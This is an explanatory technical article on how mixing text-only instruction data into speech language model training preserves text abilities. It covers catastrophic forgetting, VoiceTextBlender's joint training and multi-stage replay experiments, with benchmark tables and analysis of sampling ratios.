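# Replaying text-only instruction and preference data when training speech language models

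## Speech language models and the text abilities they can lose

A speech language model is a language model that takes speech as input, produces it as output, or both. Developers usually build one by training a text language model, called the backbone, further on audio. The backbone already has knowledge, reasoning and conversational skill, and it tends to refuse harmful requests. Training on audio often damages these abilities in text. Developers can counter this with replay, which means mixing text-only examples, such as written instructions with good answers, into the speech training.

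A cascade lets a user talk to a text model without weakening the model's text abilities. A speech recogniser transcribes the user, an unmodified text model answers, and a synthesiser reads the answer aloud. But the transcript drops the speaker's tone and emotion, which often convey sarcasm. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, add that recognition errors compound down the chain and that running several systems in series causes delay. These drawbacks explain the interest in training a single model on speech, even though doing so can weaken its text abilities.

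### How speech enters a text model

A text model splits writing into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks each one up in a table of vectors called embeddings. Its layers process the sequence of vectors and output a probability for every possible next token. Developers can add speech to this process in two ways.

One route uses an encoder and an adapter. The encoder, usually part of an existing speech recogniser, turns the sound wave into a sequence of vectors. The adapter, a much smaller network, maps those vectors into the backbone's text embedding space, so the backbone receives text and audio as a single sequence. The reference model in *LLaSO* (2025), an open framework for speech-language research, is an example. Its encoder comes from the recogniser Whisper and emits one vector for every 40 milliseconds of sound, its adapter has two layers, and its backbone is a Llama model with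 about 3 billion parameters. Ten seconds of speech therefore take up about 250 positions in the sequence. The vocabulary does not change, and the model answers only in text.

The other route adds speech tokens to the vocabulary. *PhonoVoxtLM* (Liang, Onda and Watanabe, 2026) uses a frozen tokeniser that assigns each short stretch of sound to one of 2,000 clusters. Each cluster number becomes a token in a 10,000-entry vocabulary shared with pieces of text. The backbone can then predict speech the same way it predicts text, and a separate network turns the predicted tokens back into sound. The architecture need not change apart from the larger vocabulary, as with the models described in *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (2025), which follow the earlier SpeechGPT.

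Some systems use both continuous encoder features and discrete speech tokens. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes Audex, an NVIDIA model that takes in audio through an encoder and adapter and produces speech as discrete tokens, 50 for each second. Adding these tokens and others for non-speech sound increases its vocabulary from 131,072 entries to 205,312. *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that combines the two only in its input, by adding continuous encoder features to the embeddings of discrete speech tokens.

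### What the training examples contain

Whichever route the audio takes, a training example has a context and a target. The model reads the context and learns to predict the target one token at a time. For a context *C* and a target of *N* tokens, Liang and colleagues write the loss, before a smoothing adjustment, as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid C,\, y_{<t})$$

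where *θ* stands for the model's weights. The loss falls as the model gives the correct tokens higher probability. Context tokens influence the prediction but carry no loss of their own. The contents of the four examples below are invented, with instructions modelled on Audex's templates.

| Task | Context (no loss) | Target (loss on every token) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | The instruction "Transcribe the speech in the input audio", then the embeddings of a recorded sentence | English: The train leaves at nine. |
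| Speech synthesis | The instruction "Generate speech for this transcription", then "The train leaves at nine." | About 100 speech tokens, for two seconds of sound |
| Spoken question answering | The embeddings of the recording, with the written question "When does the train leave?" | At nine. |
| Text-only chat | The written request "Tell my boss politely that I'll be late." | Good morning. My train is delayed, so I expect to arrive at half past nine. |

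In a multi-turn conversation, the loss is normally computed only on the model's turns, not the user's. *VoiceTextBlender* (Peng, Puvvada and colleagues, 2024) does this for the text conversations it mixes with speech.

Training a model to reproduce example responses like these is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training instead uses pairs or rankings of responses to the same prompt that show which response people or a judge prefer, and it makes the preferred kind more probable relative to the rejected kind. Some methods train directly on the pairs, while others first fit a reward model to the preferences and then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward. The judge can be a simple program. For example, in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built pairs in which the preferred response met every constraint in the prompt and the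 rejected one broke at least one.

A chat backbone has often been through both kinds of training before it is trained on any audio. If a developer then trains it on only the data in the first three rows of the table, no term in the loss rises when its answers to written requests get worse, and nothing in the data corrects the damage.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. It happens because old and new abilities share the same weights, and training adjusts those weights to reduce error on the new data. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which describes the further training of an open text model, traces the observation to McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and French (1999).

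The damage to a speech model's text abilities can be narrow or total. The audiobook data behind *Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers* (2026) never contained the special token that marks the end of an answer, so the model lost the ability to produce it and its responses failed on format. The developers fixed this by inserting the token after about a fifth of the text segments in the speech data, chosen at random. *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling* (2026) describes a model that had all of its weights fine-tuned on transcription. It then failed to translate, simplify or summarise what it heard, often repeating a single token. A version with newly added layers gave coherent answers even though it was also trained only on transcription, so replay is not the only way to keep these abilities.

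Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, give forgetting a number. They feed the same text to the original model *Q* and the speech-trained model *P*, and add up how far the two sets of next-token predictions diverge:

$$F = \sum_{w} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(w_{i+1}\mid w_{\le i}) \,\|\, P(w_{i+1}\mid w_{\le i})\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D* is zero when the predictions are identical. Misalignment is a separate quantity that measures how differently the speech-trained model responds to the same content given as speech and as text. Text replay affects forgetting directly and misalignment at most indirectly.

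Across versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on two speech collections, *F* accounted for about three quarters of the variation in text accuracy. Ordinary next-token training on that speech produced more forgetting than training the model to imitate the original model's predictions, but the extra forgetting had limited effect on average text accuracy. Evidently, a model's predictions can change considerably before its multiple-choice scores do. The experiments started from a base model with no instruction tuning, so they could not show what happens to chat behaviour or refusals.

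### An account of what changes inside the model

In *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) examined the model's weights to study how text ability is lost. They used LLaMA-Omni, an encoder-and-adapter design, with Llama backbones of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and focused on the first training stage, in which the backbone learns to understand speech. They defined a weight's importance as the change in loss from setting it to zero. Testing every weight separately would take far too long, so they estimated importance as the size of the weight multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to it.

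The estimate does pick out weights that matter. On text input, the 8B model had a perplexity of 3.12, a measure of how poorly it predicts text. Zeroing the 3% of weights with the lowest scores raised perplexity to 3.19, zeroing a random 3% raised it to 5.47, and zeroing the 3% with the highest scores raised it to about 260,000.

Speech training then changed how the weights important for text were distributed across layers. In the 1B model, peak importance moved from the later-middle layers to much earlier ones. In the 8B model, importance fell across all layers, but the profile kept roughly the same shape. Text accuracy also fell, with the 8B model dropping from 58.7% to 55.7% on Web Questions, a set of factual questions. Lower learning rates for the most important layers kept accuracy at 57.6%, and LoRA, which trains small added low-rank matrices while the original weights stay fixed, kept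 it at 56.7%. Both methods kept the importance profile close to the original and improved answers to spoken questions.

Wang and colleagues regard the shift in importance as the main mechanism of the degradation, but their results fit that explanation only loosely. The 1B model had the more severe shift but smaller losses, dropping 0.7 and 2.4 points on the two question sets, against 4.7 and 3.0 for the 8B model. The two remedies also restrain the whole update, so they might protect text accuracy even if the shift were only a by-product. The researchers studied one architecture and tested only factual questions. They did not train with text replay or test instruction following or refusals.

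The course of training matters too. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three speech recognisers with language-model decoders on five Chinese dialects and tracked their errors in Mandarin. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, all three broke down within the first few updates. Two recovered, but their Mandarin stayed worse than before. Preventing the early breakdown in those two did not stop their Mandarin from deteriorating later. At 10⁻⁵, one of the three learned the dialects with almost no loss of Mandarin. These results measure transcription errors, so they are only a hint about text abilities, but they suggest that update size deserves attention alongside the data.

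### Replay and its alternatives

Replay mixes examples of earlier training data, or a substitute for them, into later training. In a speech model, this means adding rows like the last one in the table of training examples. A substitute is often necessary because the backbone's original data are secret. One substitute is self-generated replay, in which the model itself writes the responses before the new training begins. The developers of Jupiter-N could use both original data and self-generated responses, since the original model's training data were public. In a toy experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a text model with 2 million parameters learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn, and self-generated replay eliminated the forgetting of earlier tasks.

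Three other methods have the same aim:

- Freezing the backbone, as in *Freeze-Omni* (2024), leaves its weights untouched, whereas replay lets them change and uses text examples to hold text behaviour in place.
- LoRA restricts the form that changes to the weights can take, whereas replay puts text behaviour into the loss.
- Merging combines the weights from before and after training once training is over, whereas replay acts while the weights are still changing.

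Developers can combine these methods, and *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) does so with merging, replay and LoRA-like techniques.

The idea comes from continual learning, the study of how to train networks on a sequence of tasks. Speech recognition researchers adopted it early, and methods that reuse past data worked better than the alternatives in the experiments in *Towards Lifelong Learning of End-to-end ASR* (2021). The closest precedent for speech language models is in vision. In *VILA* (2023), training a language model on image–text pairs alone cut its text-only accuracy by more than 17%. Mixing text-only instruction data into the later fine-tuning restored text accuracy to the level of a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on the same text, and also improved visual results. Peng and colleagues cite this work as an inspiration for their speech model.

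### Measuring what a model keeps

| Test | What it measures | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge | Four-choice questions across many academic and professional subjects; guessing scores 25% |
| GSM8K | Mathematical reasoning | School-level word problems; share of correct final answers |
| BBH | Complex reasoning | A collection of difficult reasoning tasks; share correct |
| IFEval | Precise instruction following | Requests with constraints on length, format or wording, from 25 templates; a program checks compliance |
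| IFBench | Instruction following with unfamiliar constraints | 300 prompts with 58 other constraints; a program checks compliance |
| ArenaHard | Chat preference | A judge model compares answers to difficult user requests with a reference model's answers |
| Word error rate (WER) | Transcription | Errors divided by the number of words in the reference; lower is better |
| BLEU | Translation | Overlap of word sequences with a reference translation; higher is better |
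| Harmful-response rate | Refusal | Share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully instead of refusing; lower is better |

Some of these tests are more sensitive than others. Pyatkin and colleagues designed IFBench because many models, some with only 2 billion parameters, already scored above 80% on IFEval, and most had overfitted to its small set of constraints. ArenaHard is a substitute for human votes. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 98.6% agreement between ArenaHard's rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different models.

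A model that keeps one text ability may still lose another. Kong and colleagues compared Qwen3-Omni, which handles speech and images, with its text-only counterpart. The two scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (80.4 and 80.9), and on ArenaHard (55.1 and 56.0), but on IFBench Qwen3-Omni scored 52.4 against 62.2. Qwen3-Omni's training covered more than speech, so speech alone may not explain the gap. Audex shows a milder version of the pattern despite a large amount of text in its training. Its score on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, went from 86.3 to 86.4, while its IFBench score fell from 82.9 to 77.8.

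Instruction-following and chat-preference scores can even move in opposite directions. When Pyatkin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter text model to satisfy checkable constraints, its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval, another chat test judged by a model, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its MMLU score fell only from 68.7 to 66.4.

Refusals need a separate test, because fine-tuning on speech can weaken them and the knowledge, instruction and chat scores do not measure whether a model turns down harmful requests. For a speech model, the test must present the same request once as text and once as audio.

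## Training on text and speech together in one stage

Joint training, the simplest form of replay, puts text-only and speech examples in the same training stage. The best-documented early case is VoiceTextBlender, a model with about 3 billion parameters that takes speech and text as input and answers in text. Peng and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and NVIDIA, described it in October 2024 and presented it at NAACL 2025. They also trained three comparison models without the text examples, so their results show what the text contributed.

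A month earlier, several of the same researchers had tried joint training on translation alone in *EMMeTT* (Żelasko, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They started from a text translation model that averaged 39.4 BLEU over six language pairs, added a speech encoder and trained all the weights. When they trained it on speech only, its text translation score fell to 0 in every pair. When about half of the training steps used text, the model averaged 39.6 on text translation, and its speech translation score rose from 33.9 to 34.4. VoiceTextBlender tested whether the same approach could protect the broader abilities of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following.

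### The model and its starting point

VoiceTextBlender has an encoder, an adapter and a backbone. The encoder has 609 million parameters and comes from Canary, an NVIDIA model that transcribes and translates English, German, Spanish and French. The encoder outputs one vector for every 80 milliseconds of sound. The adapter has 52 million parameters, which start from random values, in two Conformer layers that combine attention with convolution. The backbone is Google's Gemma, with 2.5 billion parameters.

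Training updates every weight in the encoder and adapter but changes the backbone only through LoRA. Where the original model multiplies its input by a matrix *W*, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where *B* and *A* are narrow matrices whose product has a rank of at most 32. Peng and colleagues added such pairs to the linear layers in the attention and feed-forward parts of the backbone. The pairs contain 36 million weights, about 1.4% of the backbone's total.

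Peng and colleagues' most important design choice was to instruction-tune the base Gemma model themselves before any speech training. They did not use Google's chat version because they had no access to its chat training data. Instead, they tuned the base model on multi-turn conversations from the training data of Nemotron-4 340B, an NVIDIA text model, and then replayed the same conversations as the text-only part of the joint training.

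Reusing the original text data made the comparison cleaner, since a change in text scores could not come from different text data. It also favoured replay, because the text examples reinforced what the model had just learned. Substitute data may instead teach a different style of answer or leave out behaviour that the original data taught.

### One loss for both kinds of data

Peng and colleagues use the usual next-token loss on the response *Y*, given the speech *S* and the written text *X*. A text-only example has no *S*, but otherwise the loss is the same. Because training draws the different kinds of data at fixed rates, the objective amounts to a weighted sum:

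$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{speech}}(\theta)$$

with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D_{\text{text}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(Y\mid X)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{speech}} = \sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}_{(S,X,Y)\sim D_k}\big[-\log p_\theta(Y\mid S,X)\big]$$

Here *θ* stands for the trainable parameters, *λ* for the weight on text, and *w*ₖ for the share of each speech dataset *D*ₖ within the speech part, so the *w*ₖ add up to one.

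Replay protects text abilities through the gradient of this sum. When joint training begins, the backbone has just finished training on the text conversations, so its text loss is already low and the text examples change the weights little. The speech examples move the LoRA weights in whatever direction reduces the speech loss. If that direction makes the model worse at written conversation, the text loss rises and its gradient starts to counteract the change. The text gradient does not oppose changes that help with speech without affecting written answers.

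Written prompts bypass the encoder and the adapter, so those two parts learn only from speech. Text replay acts on the LoRA weights alone.

### Putting speech into written instructions

Most of the speech data is for transcription and translation. This portion is the 85,000 hours of audio used to train Canary, and each task has one fixed written instruction per language.

For spoken question answering, Peng and colleagues had a larger text model, Gemma 2 27B, write a question and an answer for each transcript from 20,000 hours of English audio. From a sentence about opening a lid, it produced a question about what to open and the answer "The lid." The recordings are real and cover many acoustic conditions, but the questions vary little and are always written, and the answers are short. When Peng and colleagues gave a purely spoken instruction to SALMONN, an earlier speech language model trained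 on this type of data, it tended to transcribe the instruction instead of carrying it out.

They built mixed speech-text instructions to fix this. The procedure starts from an ordinary written request with a good response:

1. A script picks a random run of consecutive sentences from the user's message.
2. A speech synthesiser reads those sentences aloud.
3. The audio takes the place of the sentences in the prompt.
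4. The written response stays as it was and serves as the target.

Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a three-sentence message about the future of AI, in which audio replaces only the middle sentence. The audio can also come first or last, or replace the whole message. About 310,000 requests from two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Magpie, yielded 546 hours of audio. It all came from a single synthesiser, so the acoustic range is narrow.

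The mixed data resembles text replay in its varied instructions and well-written responses, but every prompt contains some audio. The comparison models also trained on this data, so their text scores indicate whether good written responses are enough to protect text abilities when no training prompt is text-only.

### What a text share of 0.15 means

Peng and colleagues give text-only conversations a sampling ratio of 0.15. That figure is easy to misread as 15% of the examples, because the batches differ in size. Training ran for 100,000 steps on 64 GPUs, and at each step a GPU processed either four speech examples or one text conversation. If 15% of these small batches contained text, the totals are

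$$\text{text: } 0.15 \times 64 \times 100{,}000 \times 1 = 0.96 \text{ million}$$

$$\text{speech: } 0.85 \times 64 \times 100{,}000 \times 4 = 21.76 \text{ million}$$

Text then makes up about 4% of the examples. The same arithmetic shows how often the model saw each dataset.

| Data | Examples available | Sampling ratio | Examples drawn | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only conversations | 94,000 | 0.15 | 0.96 million | 10 |
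| Transcription and translation | 32.8 million | 0.7556 | 19.3 million | 0.6 |
| Spoken question answering | 4.1 million | 0.0378 | 0.97 million | 0.2 |
| Mixed instructions from Alpaca | 55,300 | 0.0189 | 0.48 million | 9 |
| Mixed instructions from Magpie | 254,500 | 0.0378 | 0.97 million | 4 |

The first three columns come from the paper, and the last two are based on the assumption that each GPU's batch held only text or only speech. The paper specifies only that the ratios control sampling when batches are formed. The README of the released code, which Ecosyste.ms' *nemo_voicetextblender* reproduces, points to a configuration file for the training run but does not explain the sampling either.

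The assumption is probably right. Peng and colleagues cite the data-loading method of Żelasko and colleagues, who built separate batches for text and audio and picked one kind at random for each training step. NVIDIA's *Lhotse Dataloading*, the documentation for this software, describes the same option with adjustable weights. The four speech ratios also fit the assumption, because they match the result of setting aside 0.15 for text and dividing the remaining 0.85 in the proportions 20 : 1 : 0.5 : 1.

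Other readings would give very different numbers. The software can also combine a text batch and a speech batch at every step. In that case, one example in five would be text, the model would have trained on each conversation about 68 times, and the 0.15 would not have affected the balance between text and speech. If 0.15 were instead the share of examples that were text, with the same batch sizes, the model would have trained on each conversation about 28 times.

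Even under the most likely reading, 4% understates the influence of the text. Training code commonly averages the loss within each batch before combining the batches from different GPUs. If this code did so, one conversation carried as much weight as four recordings together, and *λ* in the joint objective was 0.15. The paper does not give the figures needed to work out the text's share of the tokens on which the loss was computed, but it could be well over 15%. The transcription and translation recordings average about nine seconds, enough for perhaps a few dozen tokens of transcript, while the model's turns in a long conversation can run to hundreds of tokens.

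Text can also make up a larger share of the examples than of the batches. When Żelasko and colleagues adapted a text translation model to speech, they used text for half of the training steps. Text batches averaged 251 examples and audio batches averaged 30, so text made up about 89% of the examples.

### What happened without the text

All three comparison models trained only on speech-related data. The first had the same design as VoiceTextBlender. The second kept the backbone frozen and didn't use LoRA. The third trained in two stages, first for 100,000 steps with the backbone frozen and then for 15,000 steps with LoRA. The table gives their text scores in per cent, next to those of the instruction-tuned Gemma they all started from.

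| Training | GSM8K | IFEval | BBH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text backbone, before speech training | 24.8 | 20.9 | 33.2 | 35.5 |
| Joint text and speech, LoRA | 23.6 | 22.4 | 30.0 | 34.8 |
| Speech only, LoRA | 2.4 | 12.9 | 0.2 | 24.6 |
| Speech only, frozen backbone | 24.8 | 20.9 | 33.2 | 35.5 |
| Speech only, two stages | 6.8 | 18.7 | 26.2 | 25.9 |

The next table gives their speech scores. The translation column is the mean BLEU over six language pairs. The question-answering column is the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged correct on recordings of financial speech. The last column gives scores on IFEval requests converted to synthetic speech.

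| Training | English WER (lower is better) | Speech translation | Spoken question answering | Spoken IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint text and speech, LoRA | 7.90 | 31.1 | 82.8 | 19.1 |
| Speech only, LoRA | 7.83 | 31.2 | 82.8 | 18.1 |
| Speech only, frozen backbone | 9.96 | 25.3 | 2.8 | 15.0 |
| Speech only, two stages | 8.92 | 28.4 | 66.6 | 13.5 |

Speech-only training with LoRA, which changes only a small set of added weights, reduced mathematical reasoning from 24.8% to 2.4% and MMLU to the level of guessing. Peng and colleagues therefore conclude that LoRA alone cannot preserve text abilities. Adding the text conversations brought all four scores back to the backbone's level or close to it. The two models were almost equal on speech, with an English word error rate of 7.90 with text and 7.83 without.

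The speech-only model's BBH score of 0.2% probably reflects both lost reasoning ability and answers that the scoring program could not recognise. Many BBH tasks offer only a few possible answers, so a model that guessed in the right format would score far higher. Format explains the MMLU result less easily, because the evaluation software normally compares the probabilities of the four options and does not require the model to write out an answer.

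The two IFEval columns also suggest that the damage depended on whether the request was spoken or written. The speech-only model satisfied 18.1% of spoken requests and 12.9% of written ones. The joint model did better on written requests, satisfying 22.4% of them and 19.1% of spoken ones. Speech-only training evidently preserved much of the model's instruction-following skill, but the model used it less reliably when the prompt contained no audio.

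That fits the contents of the speech data, one fifteenth of which was mixed instructions. The speech-only model therefore did practise giving full, well-written responses to general requests, but this did not prevent its answers to written prompts from getting worse. The result supports including examples with text-only prompts. It does not prove that the lack of audio made the difference, because the replayed conversations also differed from the mixed instructions in content and length, and the backbone had already trained on those conversations.

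Freezing the backbone necessarily left the text scores unchanged, but speech performance was much worse. The frozen model scored 2.8% on spoken question answering, although the judge gave no credit for answers that only copied the context, so a model that transcribed the recording instead of answering would score zero. The frozen model still satisfied 15% of the spoken IFEval requests, so it understood some speech.

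Two-stage training scored in between on most speech tasks and preserved much of the model's BBH score. The model's GSM8K score still fell to 6.8% and its MMLU score to near chance, after only 15,000 steps with LoRA. Shorter training on speech reduced some of the damage but could not replace text examples.

Joint training produces one set of weights that works for both speech and text. With LoRA, a developer could in principle recover the original backbone exactly by switching off the added matrices, but only while a conversation is entirely written. Once a user speaks, the model needs the matrices to understand speech well, so they have to stay on while it handles any text in the same conversation.

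Peng and colleagues call the jointly trained model's text scores comparable to the backbone's, which is fair for three of the four tests. The 1.2-point drop on GSM8K could be due to chance, since the test has only about 1,300 problems. The 3.2-point drop on BBH is harder to dismiss, because it is a tenth of the original score and the test has about 6,500 questions. The rise on IFEval is too small to count as an improvement.

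The comparison also lacks a control. The estimate above implies that the joint model made about ten more passes through the text conversations, while the backbone was scored before that extra training. A model trained on the same additional text without speech would show whether the extra text raises scores by itself. If it does, speech training lowered the scores by more than the table suggests, and the extra text offset part of the loss.

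VoiceTextBlender's speech results also compare well with those of larger models. It satisfied 19.1% of the spoken IFEval requests, against 14.7% for the 7-billion-parameter SALMONN and 14.0% for Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, which is about the same size as SALMONN. It did worse than Qwen2-Audio on a spoken chat benchmark that includes questions about emotion and the speaker's identity, which VoiceTextBlender's training data did not cover. Peng and colleagues did not report the larger models' scores on written prompts, so it is unclear whether those models had kept their text abilities by other means.

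### Conversations over several turns

Every speech-related example in VoiceTextBlender's training data had a single turn, while the text conversations had several. The model could still hold a conversation of several turns in which the user switched between speech and text.

In the main demonstration, a user says in a recording that they have had a headache since the night before, took ibuprofen and went to bed early. In the same message, they ask in writing for three suggestions. They then ask in writing for one more, and then ask aloud where to find doctors near Santa Clara. The model's replies follow the conversation throughout, even numbering the additional suggestion as the fourth. However, one of its first suggestions is to take a pain reliever such as ibuprofen, which the user has already done.

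The likely explanation is that speech and text share one embedding space, so a skill the backbone learned from text, such as referring back to an earlier turn, can also work on speech. If this holds generally, developers can use written multi-turn conversations without producing spoken versions.

The evidence for this is thin. Peng and colleagues show selected examples but report no score on a multi-turn benchmark, and they do not show how the speech-only model handles such conversations. The backbone had learned multi-turn chat before joint training began, so the ability may have survived from that stage without help from replay. Running the same conversations through the speech-only model would help separate the two explanations.

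The other demonstrations also show that the model can do a task, but not how often it succeeds. The model transcribed speech when told to "write down" the content, although its training had always used the word "transcribe". It translated spoken Spanish into French, although every translation pair in training had English on one side. It also solved a maths problem given partly in speech and partly in writing, and answered questions about a recording of two people talking over each other.

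### One small model and one text share

The backbone was weak before speech training. Its MMLU score was about ten points above guessing, and it satisfied about a fifth of the IFEval requests. A model this weak has few abilities to lose, and a small absolute drop can be a large share of what it had. The experiment cannot show whether the same recipe would preserve the finer skills of a much stronger chat model.

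Peng and colleagues also tried only one text share, so they did not test whether half as much text would have been enough or whether more would have recovered the lost points on BBH. Kong and colleagues had to raise the text ratio from 0.75 to 0.88 in their single-stage run to stop a sharp fall in text scores, so the right amount varies. Peng and colleagues also did not combine replay with full fine-tuning of the backbone. The translation experiment by Żelasko and colleagues suggests that joint training can work without LoRA, but only for a skill that the text and speech data shared.

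VoiceTextBlender's training ended with supervised fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues warn that, without reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model may hallucinate or behave unexpectedly. *JoyAI-Talker* (2026) describes a later voice model trained on speech and text together, first through supervised fine-tuning and then through direct preference optimisation, which trains directly on preference pairs.

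None of the tests measured refusals, in writing or in speech. The closest published example is the answer about finding a doctor. In it, the model states that it cannot give medical advice, although it had done so two turns earlier, and then lists places to look.

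## Replaying text through several speech training stages

VoiceTextBlender learned all its tasks in a single stage, but many speech models learn theirs one after another, for example transcription, then speech synthesis, then answering spoken questions. Each stage can damage abilities the model already had. In *Rethinking Continual Learning for Speech and Audio*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this sequential training as continual learning, even though it isn't called that.

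*Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training* (Hsiao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested replay across several speech training stages. The backbone was the language part of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which satisfied 67.1% of IFEval requests before any speech training. VoiceTextBlender's backbone satisfied about a fifth, so this model had far more instruction-following skill to lose. It also learned to produce speech, unlike VoiceTextBlender.

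### The replay rule

The model represents speech as tokens from 10,000 clusters, added to the vocabulary. Training updates LoRA matrices in the self-attention layers and every weight in the embeddings, the output layer and the last five self-attention layers. The three stages run in this order:

| Stage | Prompt | Target | Replayed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transcription | Written instruction and a recording | Transcript | Text instructions |
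| 2. Synthesis | Written instruction and a written sentence | The sentence word by word, each word followed by its speech tokens | Text instructions, transcription |
| 3. Spoken question answering | Spoken question | Transcript of the question, written answer, then the answer word by word in text and speech | Text instructions, transcription, synthesis |

Before each stage, a random sample from every earlier dataset joins the new data. If *D*ᵢ is the dataset for stage *i* and |*D*ᵢ| is the number of examples in it, the model trains on

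$$D_i' = D_i \cup \bigcup_{j=0}^{i-1} \text{Sample}\big(D_j,\; s\,|D_i|\big)$$

with *s* = 0.005. The size of each sample depends on the current dataset, not on the one it comes from. *D*₀ stands in for the backbone's original instruction data, which Meta has not released. Hsiao and colleagues used Magpie-Air, a public collection of about 3 million requests and answers that Llama 3 8B, an older and smaller relative of the backbone, had generated.

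The first two stages use LibriSpeech, 960 hours of audiobook recordings. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for librispeech_asr* lists the sizes of its three training parts, which give

$$28{,}539 + 104{,}014 + 148{,}688 = 281{,}241$$

$$0.005 \times 281{,}241 \approx 1{,}406$$

The first stage replays about 1,406 written instructions, or roughly one in every 50 batches of four examples. The synthesis stage uses the same recordings, so it replays another 1,406 text examples and 1,406 transcription examples. In the third stage, the three replayed samples together equal 1.5% of the new data. Text makes up just under 0.5% of the examples in every stage, compared with an estimated 4% for VoiceTextBlender.

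The share of text varies more when counted in tokens. Chat answers are much longer than transcripts, as in VoiceTextBlender's data, so text probably made up several times 0.5% of the tokens that contributed to the loss in the first stage. In the second stage, synthesis targets also contain the speech tokens for the whole recording, so most of the difference in length disappears.

### What the model kept in writing

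The table gives percentage scores on written questions and requests. IFEval by prompt counts a request as a success only if the answer meets every constraint in it, while IFEval by instruction counts each constraint separately. The last row, calculated from the others, shows how much of the loss replay avoided.

| Training | LLaMA-Questions | Web Questions | TriviaQA | IFEval by prompt | IFEval by instruction |
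|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text model | 70.0 | 61.5 | 78.9 | 67.1 | 77.1 |
| No replay | 14.3 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 20.1 |
| No replay, linear weight merging | 19.3 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 19.3 |
| No replay, LoRA scaled from 16 to 15 | 15.0 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 18.6 |
| Replay | 66.3 | 55.2 | 66.4 | 47.5 | 57.9 |
| Loss avoided by replay | 93% | 89% | 83% | 66% | 66% |

Replay preserved most of the model's ability to answer factual questions. The remaining gap of 3.7 points on LLaMA-Questions could be due to chance, since it amounts to 11 of the benchmark's 300 questions. The model still lost 12.5 points on TriviaQA.

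Instruction following recovered less than performance on any of the three factual tests. The replayed model failed more than half of the IFEval requests, although the original had satisfied two thirds of them. One possible reason is that a factual question only requires the model to respond with a fact it has already learned, while an IFEval request also imposes exact constraints on length, format or wording. A random sample of 1,406 general chat requests may contain few such constraints. The answers in the sample also came from a different model, which may respond differently from the backbone. Hsiao and colleagues did not test either explanation.

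The comparison with merging and LoRA scaling is weak evidence about those methods because both runs barely used them. The linear merge gave the original model a weight of only 0.02, and the scaling left the fully trained layers unchanged. Adding linear merging to replay raised prompt-level IFEval accuracy from 47.5% to 50.3% but reduced correct spoken answers on LLaMA-Questions from 28.7% to 16.7%.

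### Why synthesis did the most damage

Hsiao and colleagues also tested the model after each stage. Without replay, question answering and instruction following both fell most during synthesis training, which followed transcription training. Question answering then rose slightly in the third stage, which they attribute to the written text in that stage's targets.

The reason may be the format of the synthesis data. Synthesis is the only one of the three stages in which the whole prompt is written, and its target always repeats part of that prompt aloud. A model trained only on this data could learn to read out any written prompt, including a question it could have answered. Even a few examples of replayed text would correct this, because they make the model's response depend on what the instruction asks for. Hsiao and colleagues do not publish sample answers from the no-replay model, which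 would show how often it repeated the question instead of answering it.

If this is what happened, many of the facts were still in the weights. The size of the replay sample also suggests this, because about 1,400 chat examples per stage cannot cover the range of facts that TriviaQA tests. Replay must therefore have protected something more general than individual facts.

Experiments on text models show that such a loss of access can occur. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates. They then retrained the model from that point on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy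 returned to nearly 100%, even though the retraining had not included the tested facts. The same procedure still restored accuracy to 96% when applied at the end of training on the new people.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism that may apply to synthesis. The study used small models in which all the new answers came from one part of the vocabulary. Training first moved the internal representations of old facts in a common direction, towards that part of the vocabulary, which suddenly hid the facts without erasing them. Slower changes that differed for each fact caused lasting loss. When the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, the sudden collapse disappeared but the gradual forgetting remained.

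In synthesis training, many target tokens come from the new speech part of the vocabulary, so a similar shift is plausible. Replayed text would then move the model back towards ordinary words. The analogy is loose because synthesis targets also contain written words, and neither group studied speech.

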